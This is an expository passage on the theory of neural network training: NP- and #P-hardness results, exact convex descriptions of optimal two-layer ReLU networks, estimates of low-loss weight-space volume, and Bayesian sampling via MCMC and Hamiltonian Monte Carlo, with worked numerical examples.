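Real computers don't store irrational weights or compute exact sigmoids. In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) therefore study training with weights that are fractions whose total length is at most polynomial in the length of the training problem. Under this restriction, training with ReLU is NP-complete at any depth. Numbers gain relatively few digits from one layer to the next, so a computer can quickly check a proposed set of weights.

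When a network's units square their inputs, checking even one proposed set of weights may require working out a particular digit of a gigantic number. Starting from 2, a network with 40 squaring layers produces a number with more than a trillion binary digits. Squaring units can also compute products, since xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²), so a deep network of them can carry out any long calculation built from additions and multiplications.

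Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that training deep networks with any fixed non-linear polynomial as their activation is #P-hard, as is computing an exact volume. This means that training is at least as hard as counting all the seating plans that satisfy a given set of rules. Theorists believe that such counting is, in general, much harder than deciding whether any plan exists.

The proof uses an artificial loss that depends only on a single binary digit of the output. For hinge loss, a standard choice for classifiers, Doron-Arad and Mossel obtain a slightly weaker result. If the network also rounds the output of every unit to a fixed number of bits, as hardware does in some form, training is again in NP.

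A training problem in NP can still be hard, and restricting the weights can even turn an easy problem into a hard one. Fitting a single example is trivial with real weights. But if each weight has to come from its own list of allowed values, fitting that example can mean choosing numbers that add up to an exact target. Doron-Arad proved that this kind of training is NP-hard with one example and one hidden layer.

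NP-complete problems have a practical advantage, however. General solvers for them have become much faster since the early 2000s, while nothing comparable exists for ER, according to Bertschinger and colleagues. These solvers can also prove that a problem has no solution, which a unanimity check requires.

### Why gradient descent usually succeeds anyway

These hardness results concern the worst case. Under standard assumptions, no fast method works for every architecture and every dataset. Gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in whatever direction reduces the loss, can still work in practice, and companies routinely use it to train networks with billions of weights to a low loss. The hardness proofs use data designed to encode a puzzle, and photographs and sentences are presumably not like that. Abrahamsen and colleagues call their own theorem an "indication" of practical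 difficulty and "not an ultimate truth". Bertschinger and colleagues mention that specialised programs work well in practice on another ER-complete problem, placing as few guards as possible in an art gallery.

If a network has more hidden units than training examples, and no input appears with two different labels, we know before training that some choice of weights fits the data.

If the network has at least two more hidden units than there are examples, we can add any new input with any label and a fit will still exist. Unfortunately, the fitting networks are therefore never unanimous about an input outside the training set, just as they would not be in a class that contains every possible function. DasGupta and colleagues mention an even more extreme case, in which artificial but smooth activation functions let a small network fit any data. The hard and interesting cases are those where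 a network can fit the training data but perhaps not every possible label for a new input.

In those cases, gradient descent provides a one-sided test. Researchers can add x to the data with the opposite label and train again. If the new network fits all the data, this proves the fitting networks are not unanimous at x. If training fails, either no such network exists or gradient descent got stuck, and they can't tell which. A proof of unanimity has to come from the structure of the problem, as it did for the three dinner guests, or from a different way of writing it, such as the convex reformulation available for some networks with one hidden layer.

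## Exact descriptions of all optimal two-layer ReLU networks

A convex reformulation can describe every optimal setting of the weights in a two-layer ReLU network, which has one hidden layer and two layers of weights. "Optimal" means minimizing the training loss plus weight decay, so the description leaves out networks that are good but not optimal.

*Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* (Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci, 2024) includes an example small enough to solve by hand. The data are two points, x = −√3 and x = √3, both with target 1. Each hidden unit computes max(0, ax + b) and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight c. Training minimizes half the summed squared error plus β/2 times the sum of all squared weights, with β = 0.1.

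### One vector for each activation pattern

The method comes from Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*. Applied to this example, it works as follows:

1. List the activation patterns that a single unit can have. It can be on at both points, only at the left one, only at the right one, or at neither, so there are four.
2. Fix a pattern. The unit is now linear on the training data, since it contributes c(ax + b) where it is on and 0 where it is off. Only the products of weights matter, so the vector w = |c| · (a, b) and the sign of c can replace the three weights. Each pattern gets one vector for units that add to the output and one for units that subtract from it.
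3. Add constraints that keep the pattern valid. The weighted sum must be at least 0 where the unit is on and at most 0 where it is off.
4. Rewrite the penalty. Among the rescaled versions of a unit, which all compute the same function, the sum of squares is smallest when the incoming weights and the outgoing weight have equal length. The penalty for the unit is then β times the length of w.
5. Find the vectors that minimize the squared error plus β times their total length. The outputs and constraints are linear and length is a convex function, so this is a convex program.
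6. Turn each non-zero w back into a hidden unit. Its incoming weights are w divided by the square root of w's length, and its outgoing weight is that square root, with a plus or minus sign.

One vector per pattern and sign is enough. If two units share both, we can replace their vectors with their sum. This gives the same outputs on the training data, and the sum's length is at most the total length of the two vectors.

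The result holds only if the network is wide enough to contain all the units in some solution of the convex program. Pilanci and Ergen call the smallest sufficient width m*. *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci, 2020) proves that m* is at most one more than the number of examples. In a narrower network, the convex program still gives a lower bound on the loss, but the network may not be able to reach that bound.

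In the example, m* is 1. A single unit that is on at both points, with a = 0, can output 0.95 everywhere. The output stays below 1 because raising it further would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the error. Two units, one on at each point, do exactly as well. Together they output 0.95 at both points but 0.475 at x = 0.

### From one optimum to all of them

Pilanci and Ergen showed how to construct one optimal network. Wang and colleagues proved that, if the width is at least m*, every optimal network can be obtained from a solution of the convex program by reordering, splitting or merging units. Splitting replaces a unit with scaled copies of itself. For example, two copies with all weights divided by √2 each contribute half the original unit's output and half its penalty.

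No other optimal networks exist because two units with the same pattern and sign must have vectors pointing in the same direction. If the directions differed, the sum of the vectors would be shorter than their combined length, so merging the units would reduce the penalty.

Mishkin and Pilanci then described the full set of solutions to the convex program. If the loss is strictly convex, as squared error is, all solutions give the same outputs on the training data, since averaging two solutions with different outputs would give a lower loss. By a similar averaging argument, the vector for a given pattern and sign has the same direction in every solution where it is not zero, so only its length can vary. The lengths must be non-negative and reproduce the common training outputs. These conditions are linear equations and inequalities in the lengths, so the solutions form a polytope.

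Kim and colleagues show how the dual, a related optimization problem, determines the directions. In the example, the optimal networks fall short of the target by 0.05 at each point. A flat unit with a vector of length 1 adds 1 at both points, so it reduces the error term at a rate of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, which equals the penalty β on that length. A right-hand unit of length 1, pointing in its best direction, adds 2 at one point, so its rate is also 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. The same is true of the left-hand unit, which is its mirror image. Every other direction reduces the error term at a rate below β, so no optimal network uses it.

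If the flat unit has length s and the two side units have length t each, the solutions are all pairs (s, t) with s + 2t = 0.95. This polytope is a line segment. Across the solutions, the output at x = 0 is s + t, which ranges from 0.475 to 0.95, and the output at x = 10 ranges from 0.95 to about 4.35.

The polytope can also be used to check exactly whether all optimal networks agree on a new input. The fixed directions determine which units are on at that input, so the output is linear in the lengths. Two linear programs can therefore find the largest and smallest outputs over the polytope, as Khani and colleagues did with integer programs for their translation models. If the two outputs are equal, all optimal networks agree. If they differ, some optimal networks disagree, provided that the network has at least as many units as there are examples. A narrower network may not be able to produce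 both outputs.

### When the optimum is unique

Mishkin and Pilanci call a network "p-unique" if it is the only optimum up to permutations and splits. Such a network still has many optimal weight settings, often infinitely many, but they all compute the same function. A network is p-unique when the convex program has a single solution. To test this, we take every unit that appears in at least one solution and write its outputs on the training examples as a vector. The solution is unique exactly when these vectors are linearly independent. In the example, the vectors are (1, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 0). The last two add up to twice the first, so the solution is not unique.

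Wang and colleagues give an example with a unique solution. The inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the targets are 1, 0 and 0, and the units have no bias. The third input is the sum of the other two, so a unit that is on for both or off for both must be in the same state for the third. This leaves six of the eight conceivable patterns. With β = 0.1, only one vector in the solution is non-zero, and every optimal network, whatever its width, computes approximately max(0, 0.86x₁ − 0.79x₂).

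A set of optimal weights can have many dimensions even when every network in it computes the same function. Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ₂-regularization on the loss landscape*, solve the case of networks with single-number inputs and no bias. Without weight decay, the set of optimal weights for a sufficiently wide network of m units has 2m − 2 dimensions and is unbounded. Weight decay reduces it to m − 2 dimensions and makes it bounded. In each case, all the optimal networks compute the same function, because the data determine one slope for positive inputs and one for negative inputs.

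When the optimum is not unique, the shape of the set of optimal networks depends on the width. In the two-point example, a network with one unit has one optimum. With two units there are two optimal functions, and no path of optimal networks connects them. With three units, all the optimal networks form one connected set. Kim and colleagues prove that such stages occur in general as the width grows, and that the optimal set is always connected when the network has more units than examples. At that width, the set of weights whose penalized loss is below any given tolerance is also connected.

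Mishkin and Pilanci used the polytope to measure how much optimal networks differ on real data. For each of ten small classification datasets, they searched the optimal set for networks that did well or badly on new examples. The networks they compared on each dataset all had the same training loss and total squared weights. Test accuracy differed between the best and worst networks by more than 10 percentage points on eight datasets and by at least 20 on four. On a Parkinson's disease dataset, accuracy ranged from 65 to 88 percent. One of the searches used the test answers, so the upper figures reflect how varied the set is, not what anyone could achieve in practice.

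Kim and colleagues conjecture that random data would almost never produce a dataset with more than one optimum (up to permutations and splits). It is not obvious how this fits with gaps of 20 points. Perhaps small tables with repeated values and yes-or-no labels differ from random data in a way that allows multiple optima.

### The number of patterns

The convex program needs a list of all the patterns that a single unit can have. For n examples whose data matrix has rank r, Pilanci and Ergen quote the bound

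P ≤ 2r · (e(n − 1)/r)^r.

The rank is at most the number of input features, counting the bias as one. With n = 1,000 and r = 10, the bound is about 4 × 10²⁵. A tighter version gives about 5 × 10²¹, still far too many. But the list is manageable for small r. The tighter version gives 2,000 patterns for r = 2, about a million for r = 3 and 83 billion for r = 5.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of hidden units. For ten units, two inputs and 1,000 examples, the brute-force algorithm by Arora and colleagues takes around 10⁶³ steps, counting the possible signs of the outgoing weights. Pilanci and Ergen's estimate for the same data is about 10¹⁸ steps, ignoring constants, for any network that is wide enough. This doesn't contradict the proof that training is NP-hard with only two inputs, because that proof is about networks with a limited number of units, where the difficulty is choosing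 the best few. The convex program can use as many units as it needs. Pilanci and Ergen note that the exponential growth with the number of features is unavoidable unless P = NP.

Convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, are a partial exception. A 3 × 3 filter takes in only nine numbers at a time, so r is at most 9 however large the image is. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) shortens the list by assuming that most weights are zero. With 1,000 examples, if each unit could use only two of ten features, there would be 45 pairs of features with at most 2,000 patterns each, or at most 90,000 in total. But the optimal set then covers only networks in which most weights are zero.

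### Sampling the patterns

For most data, researchers use only a sample of the patterns. They draw a random weight vector, record which examples activate a neuron with those weights, and repeat. They then solve the convex program with the patterns they found. *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci, 2024) reports that a few thousand patterns are enough to match or exceed the test accuracy of ordinary training, even for images.

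The solution to a subsampled program may not be a global optimum. Wang and colleagues show that every stationary point of the original loss (a point where gradient descent can come to rest) is the optimum of some subsampled program. Mishkin and Pilanci use this to write down all the stationary points as well as the global optima, but their formula ranges over every subset of the patterns. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (2024) shows that, under certain assumptions, a random sample of patterns gives a loss within a factor of order √log(2n) of the optimum with high probability, where n is the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples, √log(2n) is about 2.8, so this is a weak guarantee for anyone who wants the exact optimum.

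Even a sample that reaches the global optimum can miss most of the optimal set. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026), which applies a subsampled program to learning from human preferences, cites a result that subsampling preserves the optimum under mild conditions. In the two-point example, suppose the sample contains the left-only and right-only patterns but misses the pattern that is on at both points. The program still reaches the lowest possible loss, but its only solution is a network that outputs 0.475 at x = 0. A unanimity check would therefore find agreement there, although other optimal networks output anything up to 0.95.

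### Optimal networks and good networks

When all the optimal networks agree on an output, that output is usually not guaranteed to be correct, because weight decay pulls their outputs away from the targets and so excludes the correct function from the set of optimal networks. In Wang and colleagues' example, all the optimal networks output about 0.07 at (1, 1), a training input whose target is 0.

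Allowing some tolerance makes the set more likely to contain the correct function, but the description by fixed directions no longer applies. We can still check unanimity if the list of patterns is short enough. We include the new input x, without a label, when listing the patterns, so each new input requires a new list. The output at x is then linear in the vectors, and keeping the penalized loss below the tolerance is a convex constraint. A solver can therefore find the largest and smallest outputs at x, and both are attainable if the network has at least two more units than there are examples.

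Without weight decay, networks this wide never all agree on the output for a new input, so any agreement among them depends on weight decay limiting the weights. That agreement is good evidence only if there is reason to expect that a network with small weights can compute the correct function.

### Deeper networks

*Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2021) extended the method to networks with two hidden layers, built from many small parallel sub-networks whose outputs are added. Each sub-network ends in a single ReLU unit whose inputs depend on which first-layer units are on, so the program needs a separate list of second-layer patterns for each combination of first-layer patterns.

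The number of second-layer patterns grows roughly as n to the power m₁r, where m₁ is the number of first-layer units in each sub-network. For a dataset of n = 1,000 examples with rank r = 2, a first-layer unit has at most 2,000 patterns. With ten first-layer units, the second layer has on the order of 10⁶⁰. Adding another layer multiplies the exponent by the number of second-layer units, so ten of those would give roughly 10⁶⁰⁰ patterns.

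Ergen and Pilanci tested the program on six datasets of 16 to 120 examples. It reached a lower training loss than gradient descent on all six and a lower test error on five. For larger image datasets, they sampled the patterns. They acknowledge that their sub-networks are closer in expressive power to ordinary two-layer networks than to three-layer ones, and that they had to fix limits on the first-layer weights instead of using ordinary weight decay throughout.

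*Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap* (2021) proves that finding the best parallel ReLU network of any depth is equivalent to solving a convex program, if the network has enough branches. *Path Regularization* (2021) exactly describes optimal weights for deep parallel networks by replacing weight decay with a penalty on paths through the network. Neither result covers an ordinary deep network trained with weight decay. Kim and colleagues could describe only part of the optimal set for deep networks.

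Recent papers give convex formulations for other networks, but these are not necessarily easy to solve. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) gives an exact one for networks whose weights take a limited number of values. Its variables must lie in the completely positive cone, a convex set of matrices for which even testing membership is hard, so the formulation doesn't make exact training fast. *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* (2026) uses a similar cone for deep networks without ReLU units. The paper describes its result as mainly of structural value, since a standard form of regression already finds the best predictor.

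Without weight decay, a deeper network may have no optimal weights. *Deep ReLU Networks Can Fail the Best Approximation Property* (Kassing, 2026) constructs a continuous function on a square for which the error of a tiny network with two hidden layers can get arbitrarily close to a limit but never reach it. The optimal set is then empty, although the low-loss set contains networks for every tolerance above that limit. With weight decay, optimal weights always exist for a finite dataset and an ordinary loss such as squared error, because very large weights make the total loss large.

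## Measuring how much of weight space has low loss

Nobody has an exact description of the low-loss set for an ordinary deep network, but we can still ask how large it is. Plain volume is often a poor measure because it can be infinite. For the network f(x) = abx with target 1 at x = 1, the weights with ab between 0.99 and 1.01 form a thin strip along the hyperbola ab = 1. The strip narrows only in proportion to 1/a as a grows, so its area is infinite. Researchers therefore often measure size as the probability that weights drawn from a fixed distribution have low loss. A natural choice is the distribution used to choose the starting weights for training.

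These probabilities would also show how much the fitting networks agree on new inputs. Suppose random weights fit the training data with probability p, and both fit the data and give plus at a new input x with probability q. Then a fraction q/p of the fitting networks, by volume, give plus at x.

### Guessing until a network fits

The obvious way to estimate the fraction p is to draw many networks at random and count how many fit. On average, it takes 1/p draws to find one that fits. If p is 2⁻⁵⁰, that means about 10¹⁵ draws, or 36 years at a million networks per second. Random coin flips would correctly label 50 two-category images with exactly this probability. Neural networks tend to give similar images similar labels, so a random network can be more likely to fit than coin flips, but the number of draws needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples.

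Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, used guessing as a training method. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept the networks that labeled every training image correctly. Their experiments were small, with 2 to 32 training images from two categories of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and networks with a little over 10,000 weights. The guessed networks did about as well on test images as networks with similar loss trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time. This was so even though such a network can fit the training images and still get 10,000 test images wrong. Chiang and colleagues proposed the "volume hypothesis", which holds that networks that do well on new data fill much more of the low-loss set than networks that do badly.

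Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the comparison between SGD and guessing depends on the starting weights. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD reached 83.6 percent test accuracy and guessing reached 82.8 percent. But such large starting weights make the loss tiny as soon as the labels are right, so SGD practically stops there. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 percent. They also ran SGD on guessed networks that already fitted all the images, which raised those networks' average test accuracy from 82.5 to 95 percent. At least with this little data, training finds only a small and unusually accurate part of the networks that fit the data, so a pool of trained networks is not a fair sample of them.

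Bad solutions seem to be rare among guessed networks, though. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes this to the architecture, because standard networks with random weights mostly produce simple functions. The result disappeared with an architecture that lacks this bias toward simple functions.

The effect of network size is less clear. Peleg and Hein found that extra width hardly changed the chance that a guessed network would fit the data, while extra layers reduced that chance and made the guessed networks less accurate. But *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that for matrix factorization, a simpler problem, guessed solutions get worse with width and better with depth.

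### A random walk that seeks out rare networks

For convex sets, a chain of nested bodies made it possible to measure tiny fractions. The Wang–Landau algorithm, from statistical physics, can do something similar without convexity, though it may take extremely long. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, applied it to networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. They wanted to know how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy:

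1. Start with the same estimate g for every combination.
2. Propose flipping a few weights, typically three to nine.
3. Accept the change with probability g(current combination)/g(proposed combination), or always if this ratio is above 1.
4. Multiply the estimate for the combination where the walk now stands by a factor f, which is initially about 2.7.
5. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace f by its square root and continue. Stop when f is extremely close to 1.

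Common combinations quickly get high estimates, which push the walk toward rarer ones. Once the walk visits every combination about equally often, each combination's estimate is proportional to the number of networks in it.

To save time, Pakman and colleagues restricted the walk to networks with at most five training errors and a limited range of test accuracies, so it gives only relative volumes. A walk that covered every combination of training error and test accuracy would also give absolute volumes, because the counts would have to add up to 2ᴺ for N weights. In *Density of states in neural networks*, Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) used the same algorithm to study how many settings of a binary network's weights produce each value of the loss, but they did not look at test accuracy.

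For a network of about 76,000 weights on MNIST, the most common test accuracy among perfect fits compares with SGD as follows:

| Training images | Most common among perfect fits | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% |

The gap also generally shrank with more data in the other networks they tried. This may explain why *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2026), which used larger datasets, found that typical low-loss networks generally did better than those SGD reached. However, realistic datasets are much larger than 600 images, and Pakman and colleagues' slowest run already took 645 hours, nearly four weeks.

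### The limit of very wide networks

Another approach avoids searching weight space. If we draw the weights of a very wide network at random, each output is a sum of many small random contributions. As the width goes to infinity, the joint distribution of the outputs on the n training inputs becomes Gaussian. Its covariance matrix Σ, which describes how strongly the outputs for each pair of inputs vary together, depends only on the architecture and the inputs. A network whose outputs are jointly Gaussian for every set of inputs is a Gaussian process.

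Bernstein and Yue (2021), in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*, used this to estimate the probability of the version space. For two categories, a network fits if each output has the right sign, so

p = P(z₁ has the sign of label 1, …, zₙ has the sign of label n),

where z is drawn from the Gaussian with covariance Σ. The problem now has n dimensions, one per example, however many weights the network has.

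With two examples we can calculate p by hand. Suppose the inputs are perpendicular vectors of equal length, and the network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Bernstein and Yue's formula gives a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, between the two outputs. Both outputs are then positive with probability 0.30, while the first is positive and the second negative with probability 0.20. If the first input is a training example labeled plus, about 60 percent of the networks that fit it also give plus at the second, so the architecture makes equal labels more likely even when the inputs are perpendicular.

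For more examples there is usually no simple formula, and drawing Gaussian vectors until one has the right signs would be as slow as guessing networks. Bernstein and Yue instead draw n independent Gaussian numbers and set their signs to match the labels. They weight each draw by its probability density under a rescaled version of the network's Gaussian, divided by its density under the independent Gaussians. The average weight, multiplied by 2⁻ⁿ, estimates p.

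If the architecture makes all outputs independent, p is exactly 2⁻ⁿ, as with coin flips. If it makes outputs within a category perfectly correlated and outputs in different categories exact opposites, p is 1/2 for any number of examples. The larger p is, the better a typical fitting network must do on new data drawn from the same source. For all but a fraction δ of training sets, the average error over the version space is at most

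(ln(1/p) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1).

With 1,000 examples, p = 2⁻²⁰⁰ and δ = 0.01, this is about 15 percent, even though finding one such network by random guessing would take about 10⁶⁰ draws.

Bernstein and Yue tested the bound on networks that classified digits as odd or even. The bound was well above the error of trained networks but better than chance, and it followed the right trend as the amount of data grew. For randomly assigned labels it was worse than chance, as expected when there is nothing to learn. The estimates varied little across three runs of 10,000 draws each.

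The bound is on the average error, so a small part of the version space can still have high error. Among infinitely wide networks that fit the training data, some always classify a new input differently from others, unless the outputs on the training inputs completely determine the output on the new one. This is because the networks' outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, and a Gaussian that isn't flat in any direction gives every combination of signs a nonzero probability.

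For finite networks, Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, show why the fitting set can be much larger than the number of weights suggests. Suppose a network with w units per layer fits the data. A wider network with W units per layer can reproduce it if w units in each layer have the right incoming weights, with those from the spare units near zero. The weights going into the spare units can take any values in the allowed range. With w = 10 and W = 1,000, about 10,000 of the million weights per layer have to be close to particular values. Madhow and Wang prove that networks drawn uniformly from the fitting set do well on new data if there are enough examples, but they note that drawing networks this way is infeasible.

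### The surroundings of one trained network

Guessing will never find a trained language model, but we can start from one and measure how much room there is around it. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, improved an earlier method of this kind. The basic version works as follows:

1. Take a trained network and set a limit on how much its outputs may change on a sample of inputs. Scherlis and Belrose mostly use an average of 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.
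2. Choose a random direction in weight space.
3. Find the distance r at which the change reaches the limit, by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.
4. Repeat for many directions. The volume is the average of rⁿ times the volume of a ball of radius 1, where n is now the number of weights.

In two dimensions, this says that the area is π times the average of r², which is clearly right for a circle.

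Even this local region can have infinite volume. In a set of small images of digits, some pixels are blank in every image, so the weights attached to them can grow indefinitely without changing any output. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each point by its probability density under the initialization distribution, which gives the chance that a randomly initialized network lands in the region.

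Averaging rⁿ is hard when n is large. With a million weights, a direction in which r is 1 percent longer contributes about 10⁴³²¹ times as much to the average. The largest value in the sample then accounts for nearly all of the estimate, and the directions that contribute most to the true average are usually too rare to appear in the sample.

For example, suppose a 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid extends 1 unit from its center along half its axes and 0.01 units along the other half. A line drawn from the center in a random direction has a component along many short axes, so it almost always leaves the ellipsoid after about 0.014 units. But a ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid would have a radius of 0.1. The usual estimate is therefore about 10⁸⁵⁰ times too small, and taking a few thousand more samples would hardly help.

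Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling long directions more often and dividing by a factor that corrects for the extra sampling. In the ellipsoid example, the ideal way to sample would in effect stretch the short axes until the shape was a ball, so a single direction would give the exact volume. For a real network, the ideal way is unknown. But Adam, a popular training algorithm, already keeps a running average of the squared slope of the loss for each weight, which gives a rough idea of which weights can move far. Using these averages raised the estimates considerably.

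For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability is

1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸),

or one in a number with 360 million zeros. The true probability is probably higher. The method can overestimate, but the chance of overestimating by a factor of 10ᵐ or more is at most 1 in 10ᵐ, so an error of even 100 zeros in that direction is practically impossible. There is no similar limit on how far it can underestimate, and Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close they are to the truth.

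The figure looks low because it amounts to nearly 12 decimal digits per weight, while a 16-bit number holds fewer than five, and language models usually work well with 16-bit weights. Part of the difference could be real if training moved many weights to values that were very unlikely at the start.

Comparisons between networks may be more reliable than the absolute figures. Local volume fell during training, as expected if the weights have to encode more information over time. Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image network to do well on its training data but badly on a separate set of images. Its local volume was smaller than that of a normally trained network, even when they measured both on the ordinary training images.

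### How fast the volume shrinks

All these volumes depend on the tolerance, and how they shrink as it gets smaller is also informative. Two loss functions for weights a and b between 0 and 1 illustrate this. The first is a²b², the squared error of the network f(x) = abx when its target at x = 1 is 0. The second is a² + b², which would result if each weight had its own example with target 0.

At a tolerance of ε, the first condition is ab ≤ √ε, which holds on a region of area √ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). The second condition holds on a quarter of a disc with radius √ε, whose area is πε/4.

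| Tolerance | Area where a²b² is within it | Area where a² + b² is within it |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.056 | 0.00008 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0079 | 0.0000008 |

At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the low-loss region for a²b² is about 700 times as large as the one for a² + b². Making the tolerance 100 times smaller shrinks the a²b² region by a factor of 7 and the a² + b² region by a factor of 100. Both functions have two weights, but a²b² is zero along two edges of the square, while a² + b² is zero at only one point.

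Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes this behavior in general. "Singular" models include neural networks, where there are often directions in which the weights can change without affecting the outputs. For small ε, the volume is approximately

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. For a² + b², λ = 1 and m = 1. For a²b², λ = 1/2 and m = 2, which accounts for the logarithm in the area. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) applies the same idea to the neighborhood of a single trained network. If we ignore the logarithm, multiplying the tolerance by k multiplies the volume by k^λ, which is how *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) interprets λ.

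At an ordinary minimum, where the loss curves upward in every direction, λ is half the number of weights. A smaller value means that more of the nearby weight settings have low loss than the number of weights suggests. As Hitchcock and Hoogland explain, the only known method for calculating λ exactly is intractable in general, though the values are known for deep linear networks. For other networks, researchers sample weights near the trained ones, favoring those with low loss, and measure how far the average loss lies above the starting value. They scale this difference by the amount of data and the strength of the preference for low loss, so that each weight contributes 1/2 at an ordinary minimum and less where the loss is flatter. The accuracy of the resulting estimate depends on how well the sampling works.

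The volume depends on the constant c as well as the coefficient λ. The loss 100(a² + b²) has the same λ as a² + b², but its low-loss region is 100 times smaller.

For Pythia 31M, Scherlis and Belrose found that their volume estimates shrank as if λ were half the number of weights, whereas studies of the local learning coefficient find lower values. They suspect the difference comes from using KL divergence instead of the loss, or from weighting points by their starting probability. It could also arise because the estimates miss the rare directions in which the low-loss region extends far. For example, if there are two weights, a and b, and the loss is a², the low-loss region is a strip whose area shrinks like √ε. But the distance r to its edge in a typical direction also shrinks like √ε, so an area estimate that averages r² over a few directions shrinks like ε.

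### Other regions and new inputs

A local volume includes only the points that we can reach from the trained network in a straight line without the loss exceeding a set limit. For f(x) = abx, the settings (a, b) = (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both fit perfectly, and a curve of perfect fits joins them. But the loss reaches about 0.016 on the straight line between them, so with a limit of 0.01, the local volume around (1, 1) excludes (2, 0.5).

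The estimate also omits copies of the network with reordered units, but these matter little for the total. Even 10³⁵⁰⁰ copies, roughly the number for a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, would remove only about 3,500 of the figure's hundreds of millions of zeros. Omitting regions that compute different functions is more serious, because nobody knows how many there are or how large they are.

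Small low-loss regions can contain networks that generalize better. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different amounts of data, then measured the volume of the low-loss region around each network, using the loss on a small dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on more data had much smaller volumes than those trained on the small dataset, but did far better on test images. Because their volumes are so small, we would have little chance of finding these better networks with only the small dataset, even though they also fit it.

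A large local volume also does not mean that the networks inside it agree on new inputs. Scherlis and Belrose limit the average change in output only on the inputs they measure, which for Pythia were 20 passages of text. The weights attached to the unused pixels in the digit images, for example, can take any value without affecting the measured outputs, so they add a great deal of volume. But if a new image has ink in one of those pixels, the same weights can make the networks disagree.

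## Sampling networks from the posterior

A fair sample of the networks that fit the data would show what they predict without measuring their volume. If 600 of 1,000 sampled networks predict plus for a new input, about 60 percent of all fitting networks do, even if they fill a tiny part of weight space. Researchers usually sample from the posterior, which weights each network by its prior probability and by how well it fits the data, so they don't need a sharp cutoff for what counts as fitting.

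### Avoiding the integral

A Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all weight settings, each weighted by its posterior probability. For data D, weights w and a new input x, the probability of output y is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) · p(w | D) dw, where p(w | D) = p(D | w) · p(w) / p(D).

For any one setting of the weights, p(D | w) and p(w) are easy to compute. p(D) is hard to compute because it is the probability of the data averaged over the whole prior, which is another integral over all weights. Estimating this integral on a grid would take too many points, and estimating it with weights drawn from the prior means guessing networks at random until some fit the data.

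Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids computing p(D). It takes a random walk through weight space, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability, and averages the predictions of the networks it visits. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains that the standard MCMC algorithms, called Metropolis–Hastings, only need a function proportional to the posterior.

The network f(x) = abx, with target 1 at x = 1, shows why. Suppose that the target has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the prior for each weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The posterior is then proportional to e^(−U), where

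U(a, b) = 50(ab − 1)² + (a² + b²)/2.

The simplest version of the walk proposes a small random change to the weights and divides the new posterior density by the old one. Both densities contain the factor 1/p(D), so it cancels. If the ratio is above 1, the walk accepts the change. Otherwise, it accepts with probability equal to the ratio. If it rejects the change, it counts the old setting again. For example, U is 1 at (1, 1) and 1.605 at (1.1, 1), so the walk accepts a proposed move from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1) with probability e^(−0.605), or about 55 percent.

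In a network with many weights, almost any random change makes the fit worse. Proposed changes must be tiny to have a reasonable chance of acceptance, so the walk takes a very long time to move far from its starting point.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes long moves that still have a good chance of acceptance. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a landscape of height U, so the best-fitting regions are valleys:

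1. Give the particle a random momentum, with one Gaussian number for each weight.
2. Follow its motion in many small steps, using the slope of U at each step to update the momentum.
3. Add U to the kinetic energy (half the squared length of the momentum) at the start and at the end. If the total has risen by Δ, accept the new position with probability e^(−Δ). If it has not risen, always accept.
4. Draw a new momentum and repeat.

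A particle that followed the laws of motion exactly would keep the same total energy, so the algorithm would accept every proposal. It rejects some because the small steps only approximate the true motion.

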